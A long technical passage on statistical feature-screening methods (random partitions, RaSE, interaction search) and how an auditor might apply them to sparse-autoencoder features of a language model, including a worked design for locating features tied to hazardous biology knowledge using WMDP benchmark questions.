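6. Pool the lists. Keep every feature that appears on all T of them. Then take the features that appear T − 1 times and test each one separately against the residual left by the features already kept, adding those with a p-value below 0.05. Recalculate the residual and do the same for T − 2 appearances, and so on down to two. Drop features that appear only once.

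No theorem covers the whole procedure. The two theorems apply to a single screen within one block, not to the choice of the best block, the repetitions or the pooling. The case for the full algorithm therefore depends on simulations and on how its steps work.

### What changes between partitions

If the blocks are equal in size, every partition keeps the same features in the first pass, because a feature's correlation with the label does not depend on which other features share its block, and the formula threshold depends only on the block's size. These features stay on the list from then on, so they appear on all T lists and the pooling step keeps them without a test.

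Features that pass by luck also appear on every list, however many partitions are run, because all the partitions use the same prompts and labels. With 200 examples and 272,000 unrelated, independent and normally distributed features, a single screen of the whole set at 0.333 lets through 0.4 features on average. Eight blocks of 34,000, each screened at 0.301, let through about 4 in total. Agreement among the partitions is therefore not independent confirmation. Appearing on every list shows only that a feature's correlation in this one sample was above 0.301.

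The auditor could get the same first-pass list without blocks. Screening k equal blocks at α gives the same threshold as screening the whole set at 1 − (1 − α)^k. For eight blocks and α = 0.5, the equivalent level for the whole set is 0.996. Splitting the features therefore indirectly trades more false alarms for fewer misses.

The partitions start to give different results when the algorithm forms residuals, because only the best block's survivors enter the kernel. Suppose that, in a sample of 200, features A, B, C and D are uncorrelated with one another and have correlations of 0.40, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 with the label. A, B and C pass the first screen, which has a threshold of 0.301, and D fails.

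If A and B share a block, they form the kernel and together explain 30% of the label's variance. D's correlation with the residual is then 0.27/√0.70 ≈ 0.32, so D passes the threshold. D also passes in the other cases where at least two of A, B and C share a block. But if A, B and C fall in three different blocks, only A enters the kernel. D's correlation then rises only to 0.29, the second pass adds nothing, and the run stops without D.

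With eight large blocks, at least two of A, B and C share a block in about 34% of partitions, so D appears on about a third of the lists. D must appear on at least two lists to reach the test in step 6. The next table gives the probability that a feature does so, depending on the share of partitions in which the algorithm selects it.

| Share of partitions selecting the feature | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
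|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 34% | 56% | 91% | 99.7% |

Repeating the screening averages out the effect of each random partition, so a feature like D no longer depends on a single favourable one. Repetition doesn't remove chance correlations in the sample, however, and D's may be one of them. Among 272,000 unrelated features, about 26 would have sample correlations between 0.27 and 0.301, and the algorithm can include them in the same way as D.

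A feature needs to appear on only two lists, however large T is. That is 40% of the lists when T is 5 but only 10% when T is 20. As T grows, even features that the algorithm selects in a small share of partitions will eventually reach the test. The test is also lenient, since with 200 examples a p-value below 0.05 requires a correlation of only about 0.14. Every listed feature has already had a correlation above 0.301 with some version of the residual in the same data, so most will pass.

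Repetition has no effect if the algorithm stops after one pass. This happened when Cheng and colleagues applied it to 36.8 million genetic variants, because so many correlated variants passed at once that the screening ended.

### Results with large feature sets

Cheng and colleagues simulated the two-stage algorithm with 200 examples and up to 272,000 features, ten of them important, using 100 data sets for each setting. They tried four patterns of correlation:

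- Independent: no feature is correlated with any other.
- Chain: the features form a line, and the correlation between two of them is 0.75 raised to the power of their distance. The ten important ones are next to one another.
- Cluster 0.5 and cluster 0.3: the ten important features have a correlation of 0.5 or 0.3 with one another, the unimportant ones have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, and the two groups are uncorrelated.

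The important features explain 80% of the variance in the independent case, 30% in the chain and cluster 0.5 cases, and 40% in the cluster 0.3 case. For 272,000 features, the table gives the average share of important features found, with the median number of features kept in parentheses.

| Method | Independent | Chain | Cluster 0.5 | Cluster 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Lv's iterated method, with SCAD | 0.609 (37) | 0.518 (37) | 0.654 (37) | 0.792 (37) |
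| Basic algorithm, no blocks | 0.740 (10) | 0.705 (8) | 0.862 (10) | 0.765 (9) |
| Two-stage, T = 5 | 0.796 (23) | 0.807 (20) | 0.946 (20) | 0.877 (19) |
| Two-stage, T = 10 | 0.851 (38) | 0.807 (30.5) | 0.946 (30) | 0.877 (29) |
| Two-stage, T = 15 | 0.873 (47) | 0.807 (39) | 0.946 (37.5) | 0.877 (36) |
| Two-stage, T = 20 | 0.886 (52.5) | 0.807 (45) | 0.946 (42.5) | 0.877 (41) |

The two-stage algorithm found more of the important features than either alternative in every column. Longer lists do not explain its lead over Fan and Lv's method. With ten partitions and independent features, the two-stage algorithm kept 38 features and found 85% of the important ones, while Fan and Lv's method kept 37 and found 61%.

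The comparison with the basic algorithm is less fair because the two-stage lists are much longer. With independent features and T = 20, about 44 of the 52 or 53 features kept are false alarms, compared with about 3 of 10 for the basic algorithm. An auditor worried about misses might accept the extra false alarms, but would want to know whether any reduction in misses came from the blocks or just from the longer lists.

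Cheng and colleagues conclude that a larger T can improve accuracy, with little further gain beyond 15. This holds only in the independent case. In the other three cases, accuracy is the same to three decimal places for every T, and extra partitions add only false alarms. In the chain, going from 5 partitions to 20 raised the median list from 20 features to 45 without finding another important feature.

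The difference arises because a missed feature's correlation with the response rises once the algorithm has accounted for the other features. With independent features, a typical important feature (one with a coefficient of 1) has a true correlation of 0.27 with the response, below both thresholds. Removing the effects of the other nine raises this to 0.52. The residual passes therefore find many features that the first pass missed, and how many they find depends on which features enter the kernel. More partitions give each missed feature more chances to be found.

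In the chain, the important features raise one another's correlation with the response from the start. This correlation is about 0.42 for a feature in the middle and about 0.30 for one at either end, mostly because of the neighbouring features. Once the other nine are accounted for, an end feature's correlation with the residual is only about 0.04. If an end feature fails the first pass, later passes are unlikely to recover it, however the algorithm divides the features.

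Blocks still helped in the chain, where accuracy was 0.807 with them and 0.705 without. The lower threshold is enough to explain the difference. Under a normal approximation to the simulation's set-up, a single pass would find about 69% of the important features at a threshold of 0.333 and about 80% at 0.301. These figures are close to the reported results, although the calculation involves no partitions or pooling.

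The threshold probably explains most of the gain with independent features too. Whether an important feature passes depends mainly on its own correlation and the threshold, and hardly at all on how many unrelated features are in the set. Cheng and colleagues' results for 34,000 features, where the basic algorithm's ordinary threshold is 0.301, therefore suggest how it would do on 272,000 features at that threshold:

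| | Independent | Chain | Cluster 0.5 | Cluster 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithm, 34,000 features | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Two-stage, 272,000 features, T = 20 | 0.886 | 0.807 | 0.946 | 0.877 |

No pair differs by more than 0.035. With independent features, the two-stage algorithm needed twenty partitions to match a single run of the basic algorithm at this threshold. This is because the two-stage algorithm uses only the best block's survivors and sometimes stops too early. In the earlier example, the basic algorithm would have removed the effects of A, B and C together and found D at once. Repetition therefore helps partly by making up for a loss caused by splitting the features into blocks.

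Cheng and colleagues did not run the basic algorithm on all 272,000 features with α = 0.996, which would be the decisive comparison. Without it, the simulations support the lower threshold and the residual passes but give little reason to think that random division itself improves the search.

### The effect of block size on an audit

The number of examples determines how large a block can be, and so how far the threshold falls. The next table applies the n^1.97 limit to 12 million live features, with α = 0.5. The last column gives the average number of features that would pass the first screen if all 12 million were unrelated to the label, independent of each other and normally distributed.

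| Prompts (n) | Largest block | Blocks | Threshold, whole set | Threshold, blocks | Chance survivors, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34,100 | 352 | 0.384 | 0.301 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 813,000 | 15 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 12.5 million | 1 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.7 |

With 4,000 prompts, all 12 million features fit in one block, so the two-stage algorithm is unnecessary. With 200 prompts, the first pass alone produces almost as many coincidences as there are prompts, and every partition repeats them. Using blocks therefore lowers the threshold most when examples are scarce, but the auditor then also has the least data for checking the surviving features.

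Blocks do not reduce calculation either. Each pass computes one correlation per feature, and T partitions multiply the number of passes. An auditor can save some calculation by computing the first pass only once, since all the partitions share it. Smaller blocks help when the table is too large for one computer's memory. If it is too large because it has many examples, the auditor can split the rows instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Feature Screening via Componentwise Debiasing*, and Pang and Xia (2024), in *Distributed Conditional Feature Screening via Pearson Partial Correlation with FDR Control*, split the rows and prove sure screening.

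### Methods in which a feature's block affects its score

The partition matters more when a method fits the features in a block together, because each feature's coefficient then depends on which others are in the block. Kang, Hong and Li (2017), in *Partition-based ultrahigh-dimensional variable screening*, fit one regression per block, so each block must contain fewer features than there are examples. When they combine several partitions, they score each feature by its largest absolute coefficient across them.

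In their theory, the combined screen keeps every important feature with probability tending to one if at least one of the partitions makes all of them visible and some further technical conditions hold. A feature is visible if its association with the label is large enough after adjustment for the other important features in its block. The auditor doesn't need to know which partition makes them all visible. Their bound on the number of features kept grows with each partition added.

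Kang and colleagues tested this with 200 examples and 5,000 features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. Five important features had coefficients of 3, and a sixth had a coefficient of −7.5, which made its marginal correlation with the outcome zero. They counted how often each method ranked all six among its top 200 features.

| Method | Continuous response | Yes-or-no response |
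|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation screen | 10% | 12% |
| One random partition, 357 blocks | 87% | 60% |
| Five such partitions | 93% | 64% |
| Ten such partitions | 96% | 74% |

Both the blocks and the repetition helped here because of how the features are correlated. Each feature is the sum of a component common to all 5,000 features and a component of its own. Any dozen or so features in a block give a fair estimate of the common component, so regression within almost any random block largely removes it and reveals the sixth feature's own effect. A feature masked by one particular partner would benefit much less, because a small random block rarely contains that partner.

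Wang, Dunson and Leng (2016), in *DECOrrelated feature space partitioning for distributed sparse regression*, point out that if features in different blocks are correlated, a joint regression within one block omits relevant features and gives biased coefficients, however many examples there are. Marginal correlations do not have this problem.

Wang and colleagues propose multiplying both the feature table X and the label by the matrix (XXᵀ/p)^(−1/2) before dividing the features into blocks. This makes the columns nearly uncorrelated, so the auditor can run a separate lasso on each block. For normally distributed features, Wang and colleagues prove an error bound that does not depend on the number of blocks. The matrix is only n × n, and the auditor can build it by summing one contribution from each block. To recover every important feature, the theorem requires each one's coefficient to be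 at least of order √(log p / n) times the standard deviation of the whole response. This is a stricter requirement than one based on the standard deviation of the noise alone, and it arises because important features in other blocks also act as noise.

A third approach groups correlated features together instead of dividing features at random. Sanyal and Prempeh (2026), in *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, pick the features most strongly associated with the outcome, group each with the features most correlated with it, and run a selection method within each group. An important feature that is only weakly associated with the outcome can then still be considered if it is correlated with a stronger one. They prove sure screening for a single-round version with a linear model, provided that each important feature falls into some group and the selection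 method retains it there. In simulations with up to 20,000 features, the gains depended on the pattern of correlation and on the selection method. When they ran the full procedure five times on gene data from ovarian cancer patients, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time, no gene was selected in all five runs.

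## Features that matter only in combination

The regressions that Kang and colleagues ran inside each block can reveal a feature even when other features mask its effect. But in these regressions, an active feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is active. Some capabilities may not work that way. A label can depend entirely on how two features combine, so that neither feature predicts the label alone.

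### An exclusive-or example

Suppose feature A fires when a prompt asks how to stop something, and feature B fires when a prompt is about a hazard. An auditor collects equal numbers of four kinds of prompts.

| Prompt asks how to | A: stopping | B: hazard | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| help a virus spread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| disable a DNA-order check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stop a virus spreading | 1 | 1 | 0 |
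| strengthen a DNA-order check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label is the exclusive-or of features A and B, so it is 1 when exactly one of them fires. Each feature fires on half the dangerous prompts and half the harmless ones, so its marginal correlation with the label is zero, even though the two features together determine the label.

Screening the residual does not help. The best prediction from a weighted sum of A and B is ½ for every prompt, so both coefficients are zero and the residual is no more informative than the label. The hidden feature in Fan and Lv's simulation was easier to recover because it had a large coefficient.

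The definition used so far requires an important feature to have a nonzero coefficient, which excludes A and B. *RaSE* (Tian and Feng, 2021) defines the important features as the smallest set that, once known, makes all the other features irrelevant to the label. This broader definition includes A and B, and the rest of this section uses it.

The correlations cancel exactly only for some mixes of prompts. If 40% of the prompts are about helping a virus spread, 10% are about disabling a check and each harmless kind makes up 25%, A's correlation with the label is −0.31 and B's is 0.31. Many other combinations also leave the single features correlated with the label. If the label is 1 only when two independent features both fire, and each fires on half the prompts, each feature's correlation with the label is 0.58. If each fires on a tenth of the prompts, the correlation is 0.30. A plain screen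 therefore misses only combinations in which the single-feature correlations cancel out, or nearly do.

### How features combine in language models

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how closely the combined effect of autoencoder features matches the sum of their separate effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them and recorded how the model's output changed. They calculated how much of the variation in output remains unexplained if each feature has the same effect regardless of which others are removed. By their definition, an effect that requires both of two features would leave a third of the variation unexplained, and an effect that requires exactly one of the two would leave all of it unexplained.

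The unexplained share was often small, with a median of about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, simple addition ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and measured effects. Including terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.996. Pairs mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on a set of exam-style questions, where including them raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

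These results give some reason to expect that single-feature scores will catch most of what matters. But the 18 combinations covered simple behaviours such as copying and choosing pronouns, and a dangerous capability may involve more interaction between features. Ma and colleagues also measured how features affect the output, whereas a screen measures how they vary with a label.

A feature set may also contain a single feature for the combination, which a plain screen could find. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's observation that models commonly have a direction encoding the exclusive-or of two features, but an autoencoder may not learn that direction. *PolySAE* (2026), which adds products of features to the decoder, reports that ordinary autoencoders often recover the parts of a composed meaning without representing the whole.

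### The method of partitions

Chernoff, Lo and Zheng (2009), in *Discovering influential variables*, developed an early search for joint effects, with genetic diseases in mind. The partitions in their method divide the examples, whereas the random partitions of the previous section divide the feature set. For features that either fire or do not, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a small random group of m features.
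2. Sort the n examples into 2^m cells, according to which of the m features fire.
3. Calculate the influence score I = (1/n) Σ n_j²(ȳ_j − ȳ)², where n_j is the number of examples in cell j, ȳ_j is their average label and ȳ is the overall average.
4. Drop the feature whose removal leaves I highest. Repeat until any further removal would lower I, and retain the features that are left.
5. Do this for thousands of random groups, and rank features by how often the procedure retains them.

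In the exclusive-or example, A and B sort the examples into four equal cells, each with a single label. If the auditor scales the label to have variance 1, the score I equals n/4, which is 100 for 400 examples. A group of unrelated features scores about 1. Adding an unrelated feature to A and B splits each cell in two and halves I, so dropping that feature doubles I. Dropping A merges cells with opposite labels and brings I close to zero. The elimination therefore removes unrelated features and stops at the pair.

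Chernoff and colleagues tested the method on 400 examples and 500 features, of which 10 were important but had no marginal effect. Single-feature scores ranked these ten between 50th and 493rd, no better than chance. Random groups of seven ranked them between 33rd and 161st. Scoring all 124,750 pairs put nine of the ten features in the top nine places and the tenth in 18th. Random groups do worse than this partly because a given pair appears in only about one in 6,000 groups of seven.

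Larger groups would bring more partners together, but each added feature doubles the number of cells. With 200 examples, Chernoff and colleagues recommend at most 50 to 100 cells, which limits a group to six or seven features. They acknowledge that the original method is unlikely to detect a feature with a negligible marginal effect when there are many candidates.

The proposed remedy, "resuscitation", starts from a shortlist of ten promising features. Each new group contains three features from the shortlist and four from outside it. With 1,000 features and 20,000 groups, a given shortlisted feature appears with a given feature from outside the shortlist about 24 times on average, compared with 0.8 times under uniform sampling. In one simulated data set, this moved an important feature from 351st place to 13th. In another, an important feature rose only from 389th to 85th after two rounds.

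Chernoff and colleagues also applied resuscitation to 5,407 genetic variants in 474 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 349 controls. One variant rose from about 190th place to 23rd. It lies near a gene that earlier research had linked to the disease only in patients without a particular variant of another gene. They suggest that this dependence explains why the first pass ranked it so low. The result is encouraging, but resuscitation needs at least one of the interacting features on the shortlist, and a balanced exclusive-or gives neither feature an advantage in getting there.

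### RaSE screening

RaSE, short for random subspace ensemble, also draws random subsets, but it makes them compete:

1. Draw B₁ × B₂ random subsets, arranged in B₁ groups of B₂. For each subset, choose a size between 1 and D, with every size equally likely, and then choose that many features at random.
2. Score each subset by how well its features jointly predict the label.
3. Keep the best subset in each group, which gives B₁ winners.
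4. Rank features by the share of winners that contain them.

Tian and Feng use 200 groups, set D to the square root of n and set B₂ to 20p/D, rounding down. If D is 1, the method becomes an ordinary screen of one feature at a time.

The score in step 2 determines which combinations the method can find. One option is the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts each example's label from the five most similar examples. Another is BIC, which measures how well a linear or logistic model fits, with a penalty for the model's size. BIC cannot detect an exclusive-or, because the model it scores only adds up separate effects.

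In a simulation with 200 examples and 2,000 features, the label depended on whether two features had the same sign, a continuous form of exclusive-or. Tian and Feng recorded how many top-ranked features an analyst would have to keep to include both. The median was 1,414 for Fan and Lv's plain screen, 1,487 for RaSE with BIC, and 5 for RaSE with nearest neighbours.

At these settings, RaSE draws 568,000 subsets, and a given pair appears together in about nine of them. If all nine win, each partner appears in nine of the 200 winners. An unrelated feature would appear in fewer than one on average, so the partners stand out.

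The SIRS screen ranked both partners at the top in at least 95% of runs, even though it scores features one at a time and neither partner is related to the label on its own. Tian and Feng do not explain this. The SIRS scores may reflect the partners' larger variance, which is 5 compared with 1 for the other features.

### A four-way interaction

Another of Tian and Feng's simulations has a response that depends on four features:

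y = 3√|x₁| + 2√|x₁|·x₂² + 4 sin(x₁) sin(x₂) sin²(x₃) + 12 sin(x₁)|x₂| sin(x₃)·x₄² + noise.

The fourth term multiplies functions of all four relevant features. The data contain 300 examples and 1,000 independent, normally distributed features. The table shows how many top-ranked features an analyst must keep to include all four relevant ones, at five points in the distribution over 200 runs.

| Method | 5% | 25% | Median | 75% | 95% |
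|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation screen | 264 | 570 | 709 | 885 | 984 |
| RaSE, BIC | 355 | 693 | 825 | 914 | 986 |
| RaSE, nearest neighbours | 5 | 15 | 68 | 290 | 889 |
| RaSE, nearest neighbours, one update | 4 | 8 | 51 | 446 | 910 |
| IPDC | 7 | 19 | 68 | 158 | 528 |

A random ordering would have a median of about 841, so RaSE with BIC is close to guessing. With nearest neighbours, RaSE does well in the best quarter of runs, but in the worst quarter an analyst would have to keep at least 290 of the 1,000 features. IPDC, a single-feature screen designed for interactions, has the same median and does better in the difficult runs.

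IPDC can compete here because the features affect the response individually, though nonlinearly. The first term, for example, depends on x₁ alone. In the exclusive-or simulation, where single features carry no information, IPDC's median was 1,344. An auditor could therefore try a more flexible single-feature score before a joint search, but that score would not find a pure exclusive-or.

### What the guarantee requires

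Tian and Feng prove that RaSE has the sure screening property under their Assumption 1. Each important feature must belong to some set of at most D features, such as {A, B}, for which two things hold:

- Random subsets must contain the whole set often enough. If one subset does so with probability q, then B₂q, the average number per group, must not shrink towards zero.
- Subsets that contain the set must usually beat those that do not. For a competitor without the whole set, let δ be the chance that a random subset with the set fails to beat it by a clear margin. The average of δ^(B₂q/2) over competitors, multiplied by B₂, must stay bounded.

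In a typical group, B₂q subsets contain the set. The exponent B₂q/2 is half that number, so δ^(B₂q/2) is the chance that this many subsets would all fail. The margin allows for error in estimating scores from n examples.

Under this assumption, Theorem 1 gives a lower bound c on the probability that a group's winner contains any given important feature. Suppose there are s important features and the auditor keeps the αD/c features with the highest shares, for some α above 1. All s survive with probability at least

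1 − s·exp(−2B₁c²(1 − 1/α)²),

which tends to one as the number of groups grows. The list can be this short because no winner has more than D features. The shares therefore add up to at most D, and at most αD/c features can have a share of c/α or more.

If d features must appear together before their effect is detectable, the number of subsets per group, B₂, should in theory be of order (p/D)^d. Tian and Feng tested this on Fan and Lv's hidden-variable example, where d is 2 and (p/D)² is 10,000, and RaSE with BIC worked well once B₂ reached about that level. The exclusive-or simulation succeeded with 2,840 subsets per group, far fewer than the roughly 20,000 implied by the formula.

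An iterative version needs fewer subsets because it updates the sampling weights between rounds. After the first round, each feature that appeared in many winners gets a weight equal to the fraction of winners it appeared in, and all other features get the same small weight. The second round then draws promising features often, so their partners have more chances to appear with them. With 34 million features, D = 50, one partner detectable on its own and all constants set to one, the number of subsets per group falls from about 4.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.7 × 10⁹.

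The theorem for the iterative version assumes that the first round can detect some important features on their own, which is not true of a balanced exclusive-or. The iterative version did solve the exclusive-or simulation, but with 2,000 features, the interacting features had already been drawn together by chance in the first round. Updating can also make a bad start worse, since unrelated features that are selected early are then drawn more often. This may be why the 75% figure in the four-way simulation rose from 290 to 446.

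### How often partners meet

A random partition into seven blocks of equal size puts two given features in the same block about one time in seven. The probability that they share a block at least once in T partitions is 1 − (6/7)^T, which passes 95% at T = 20.

| Features that must share a block | Chance in one partition | Partitions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/7 | 20 |
| 3 | 1/49 | 146 |
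| 4 | 1/343 | 1,027 |

But putting features in the same block does not help if the screen scores them one at a time, as the two-stage algorithm does. Pooling several kinds of single-feature score does not solve this either. Tu, Yang and colleagues, in *Ensemble-based Ultrahigh-dimensional Variable Screening*, prove that a pooled screen has the sure screening property, but their proof assumes that every screen in the pool already has it.

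The auditor could instead score every pair within each block. Twenty partitions would then require nearly three times as many scores as scoring every pair in the feature set once, and would still have a 5% chance of missing any given pair. For the same chance of a miss, the ratio is about the same for any number of blocks, because more blocks reduce the work per partition but require more partitions.

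RaSE has a similar difficulty with a large feature set. A random subset of up to D of the p features contains a given pair with probability (D² − 1)/(3p(p − 1)). For D = 50 and p = 34 million, about seven of every ten trillion (10¹³) subsets would be expected to contain the pair. With Tian and Feng's default settings, RaSE would draw only 2.7 billion subsets, and the expected number containing the pair is 0.002. Their success with 2,000 features is therefore little evidence of how RaSE would perform in a search of this size.

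A systematic search is more practical for pairs. The auditor can multiply the values of two features and correlate the product with the label. In the exclusive-or table, this correlation is −0.58. The 12 million live features form 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs, so testing them all on 4,000 prompts takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ multiplications. Hardware that does 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would need about five minutes, plus the time to move the data. Testing all triples would take about 36 years at the same speed.

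Testing so many pairs also raises the largest correlation that arises by chance, but only moderately. If the products were independent and normally distributed, its median would be about 0.12, compared with 0.086 for single features. A greater problem is that rare features seldom fire together. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of prompts fire together on an average of 0.4 prompts out of 4,000, so the data contain almost no information about their combination.

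### Making the search smaller

Screening features individually is the quickest way to shrink the problem. Cutting 12 million features to 10,000 leaves 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, few enough to score them all. This works for combinations whose members each show an effect when screened individually, such as those that require both features to fire. But the two features in a balanced exclusive-or show no individual effect, so each has only a 1 in 1,200 chance of being kept, and both are kept about once in 1.4 million cases.

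With prior grouping, the auditor keeps every feature but tests only combinations within a group. If the auditor sorts the 12 million features by topic into 1,000 equal groups, scoring all triples within groups takes about 20 minutes at the speed above. A and B would probably fall into different groups, since one concerns the kind of request and the other concerns hazards, and the search would then miss their combination. Grouping by correlation would not bring them together either, because they are uncorrelated in the table.

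Updating the sampling weights between rounds leaves every feature some chance of selection, so none is permanently excluded. This helps most when one feature in a combination has a detectable effect on its own, even if its partner does not. If neither does, the second round of sampling from 34 million features has little more information to guide it than the first.

An auditor who suspects that certain features change the meaning of others can run a separate screen on the prompts where each suspected feature fires. Among the prompts in the table that ask how to stop something, B has a correlation of −1 with the label, so an ordinary screen of those prompts would find it. Running these screens for 1,000 suspected features takes at most 1,000 times as much compute as one plain screen, which is still far less than scoring every pair. This method misses any pair in which neither feature is on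 the auditor's list, and each separate screen uses fewer prompts.

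## A worked screen for biosecurity knowledge

In this constructed example, an auditor searches for features associated with hazardous biological knowledge, using real benchmark questions and a feature set of realistic size. Steps without a named source are design choices or calculations. The search scores features one at a time, so it would miss a pure exclusive-or between features.

### The questions

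The hazardous half of the prompts comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the set, lists 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology. The set now in use has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biosecurity, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemical security (*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026).

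Academics and consultants wrote the questions to cover material close to hazardous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, and removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues therefore treat the score as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

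Many models now score highly on the biology questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results between 78% and 86% for four open models. An auditor can tell from such scores that a model knows the material, and needs the screen only to find which features are associated with that knowledge.

Looking inside the model is more useful when the score is misleading. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered the biology score, but further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protection, so the low score did not show that the knowledge was gone.

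The auditor also needs 1,273 harmless biology questions, which brings n to 2,546. O'Brien and colleagues take theirs from the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU, a general exam set. Those two sections will not supply enough, because MMLU averages only about 246 questions per subject (14,042 questions in 57 subjects). The auditor could have a language model write the rest from abstracts of ordinary biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a similar way to write 1,000 test questions.

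### Matching the two halves

Any systematic difference between the hazardous and harmless questions can produce a correlation, even if the difference is unrelated to hazard. If the harmless half were general encyclopedia text, thousands of ordinary biology features would pass the screen. *CRISP* (2025), a method for removing knowledge from a model, uses a closer contrast, between abstracts on expert-level virology and general biology. The auditor can go further and pair each hazardous question with a harmless one of similar difficulty on a similar organism or technique.

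Differences in style between the two halves can also affect the screen. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. If the longest option is correct in only 25% of the harmless questions, this property has a correlation of 0.22 with the label, about twice the threshold calculated below. The auditor should therefore equalise the lengths of the options and have one language model reword all 2,546 questions in the same style.

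A simple check is to train a classifier on surface properties alone, such as length, punctuation and the position of the longest option. If it can tell the two halves apart on held-out questions, the matching needs more work.

A harmless question can also be matched too closely to its hazardous partner. If both require the same knowledge, the features that carry this knowledge fire on both and the screen drops them. The auditor has to decide which knowledge counts as ordinary before seeing any results, because the choice of harmless questions determines what the screen can find.

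### One number per feature

Researchers reduce a feature's values across a prompt to one number in different ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the value at the last token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses either the last token or the average over up to 64 tokens. The last token's value can miss a feature that fires only in the middle of a question. An average can hide a brief, strong response. For example, a feature that fires once in 100 tokens with strength 5 has the same average as one that stays at 0.05 throughout.

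This design uses the largest value in the prompt. It leaves out the marker at the start of the text, because Templeton and colleagues saw several features fire strongly there whatever the prompt was about.

The largest value also has a weakness, because a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in 4.9% of 50-token prompts and 13.9% of 150-token prompts. If the hazardous questions were all 150 tokens long and the harmless ones 50, this meaningless feature would have a correlation of about 0.16 with the label. The paired questions must therefore be nearly the same length.

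### Setting the threshold

The example uses a set of 33,554,432 features, the size of the largest set that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The other settings, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, come from Cheng and colleagues. With these settings, a block can hold at most 2,546^1.97, or about 5.1 million, features, so the auditor needs seven blocks of about 4.8 million each.

The table compares seven blocks with two screens of the whole set. The first screen uses α = 0.5, and the second sets the threshold low enough to let through 1,000 chance survivors on average. The calculations cover only the first pass and assume that the unrelated features are independent and normally distributed.

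| | Whole set, α = 0.5 | Seven blocks, α = 0.5 | Whole set, 1,000 chance survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| Expected chance survivors | 0.7 | 4.9 | 1,000 |
| Chance of keeping a feature with true correlation 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| … 0.08 | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| … 0.10 | 29% | 42% | 81% |
| … 0.12 | 67% | 79% | 97% |
| … 0.15 | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Using blocks lowers the threshold by only 0.007, which helps a little with features near the threshold. An auditor worried about missing a feature can do much better without blocks, by deciding how many false alarms the later steps can handle and setting the threshold accordingly.

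The feature count is also too high, because it includes dead features, which cannot correlate with anything. If the auditor drops them first, about 12 million features remain. Screening these takes three blocks, and the expected number of chance survivors with blocks falls from 4.9 to 2.1.

Adding questions would help far more than dividing the features into blocks. With about 6,610 prompts, the size rule allows all 33.6 million features in a single block. The threshold falls to 0.069, the expected number of chance survivors is still only 0.7, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.10 passes more than 99% of the time. The auditor would need about 2,030 more hazardous questions and as many harmless ones. Li and colleagues put the cost of developing their 4,157 questions at more than $200,000, or about $48 each, so the extra hazardous questions might cost around $100,000.

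The auditor can screen the whole set at once without waiting for them, because the size rule is a limitation of the proof. For well-behaved features, log p only needs to be small compared with n, and here log p is about 17 and n is 2,546.

### What the blocks contribute

Saving memory is one possible reason to use blocks, but storing only the nonzero entries saves more. A full table of 2,546 prompts and 33.6 million features takes about 342 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while one block takes about 49 gigabytes and fits on a single large graphics processor. Nearly all the entries are zero. With fewer than 300 features active on an average token and 100 tokens per prompt, at most about 76 million entries are nonzero, and storing those with their positions takes less than a gigabyte.

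Blocks could also let several machines share the work. Most of that work is running the autoencoder, not calculating correlations. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's layers, but if it is 4,096, the encoder needs 4,096 multiplications per token for each feature, or about 410,000 per prompt, while the correlation needs one. The encoder's weights would fill about 275 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it makes sense to spread the features over several machines.

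A fixed division does this as well as a random one, and the auditor needs to make it only once. Dividing the features is simplest when the encoder calculates each one separately, as Anthropic's does. Other autoencoders keep only the strongest few features at each token, so the machines must compare their results to determine which features are active.

Random blocks add variety to the residuals. If a weak feature passes only when two particular stronger ones share a block, it will pass in about one partition in seven. The pooling rule requires it to appear on at least two lists. The probability of that is 43% with ten partitions and 80% with twenty, so this design uses T = 20. A screen of the whole set would find the feature without repetition, as with feature D in the earlier example.

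The screen may never use the residuals. Cheng and colleagues did not use them when they screened a similarly wide table of genetic variants. They ran one screen for each of 14 populations, and the first pass alone kept between 233,483 and 6.4 million variants each time.

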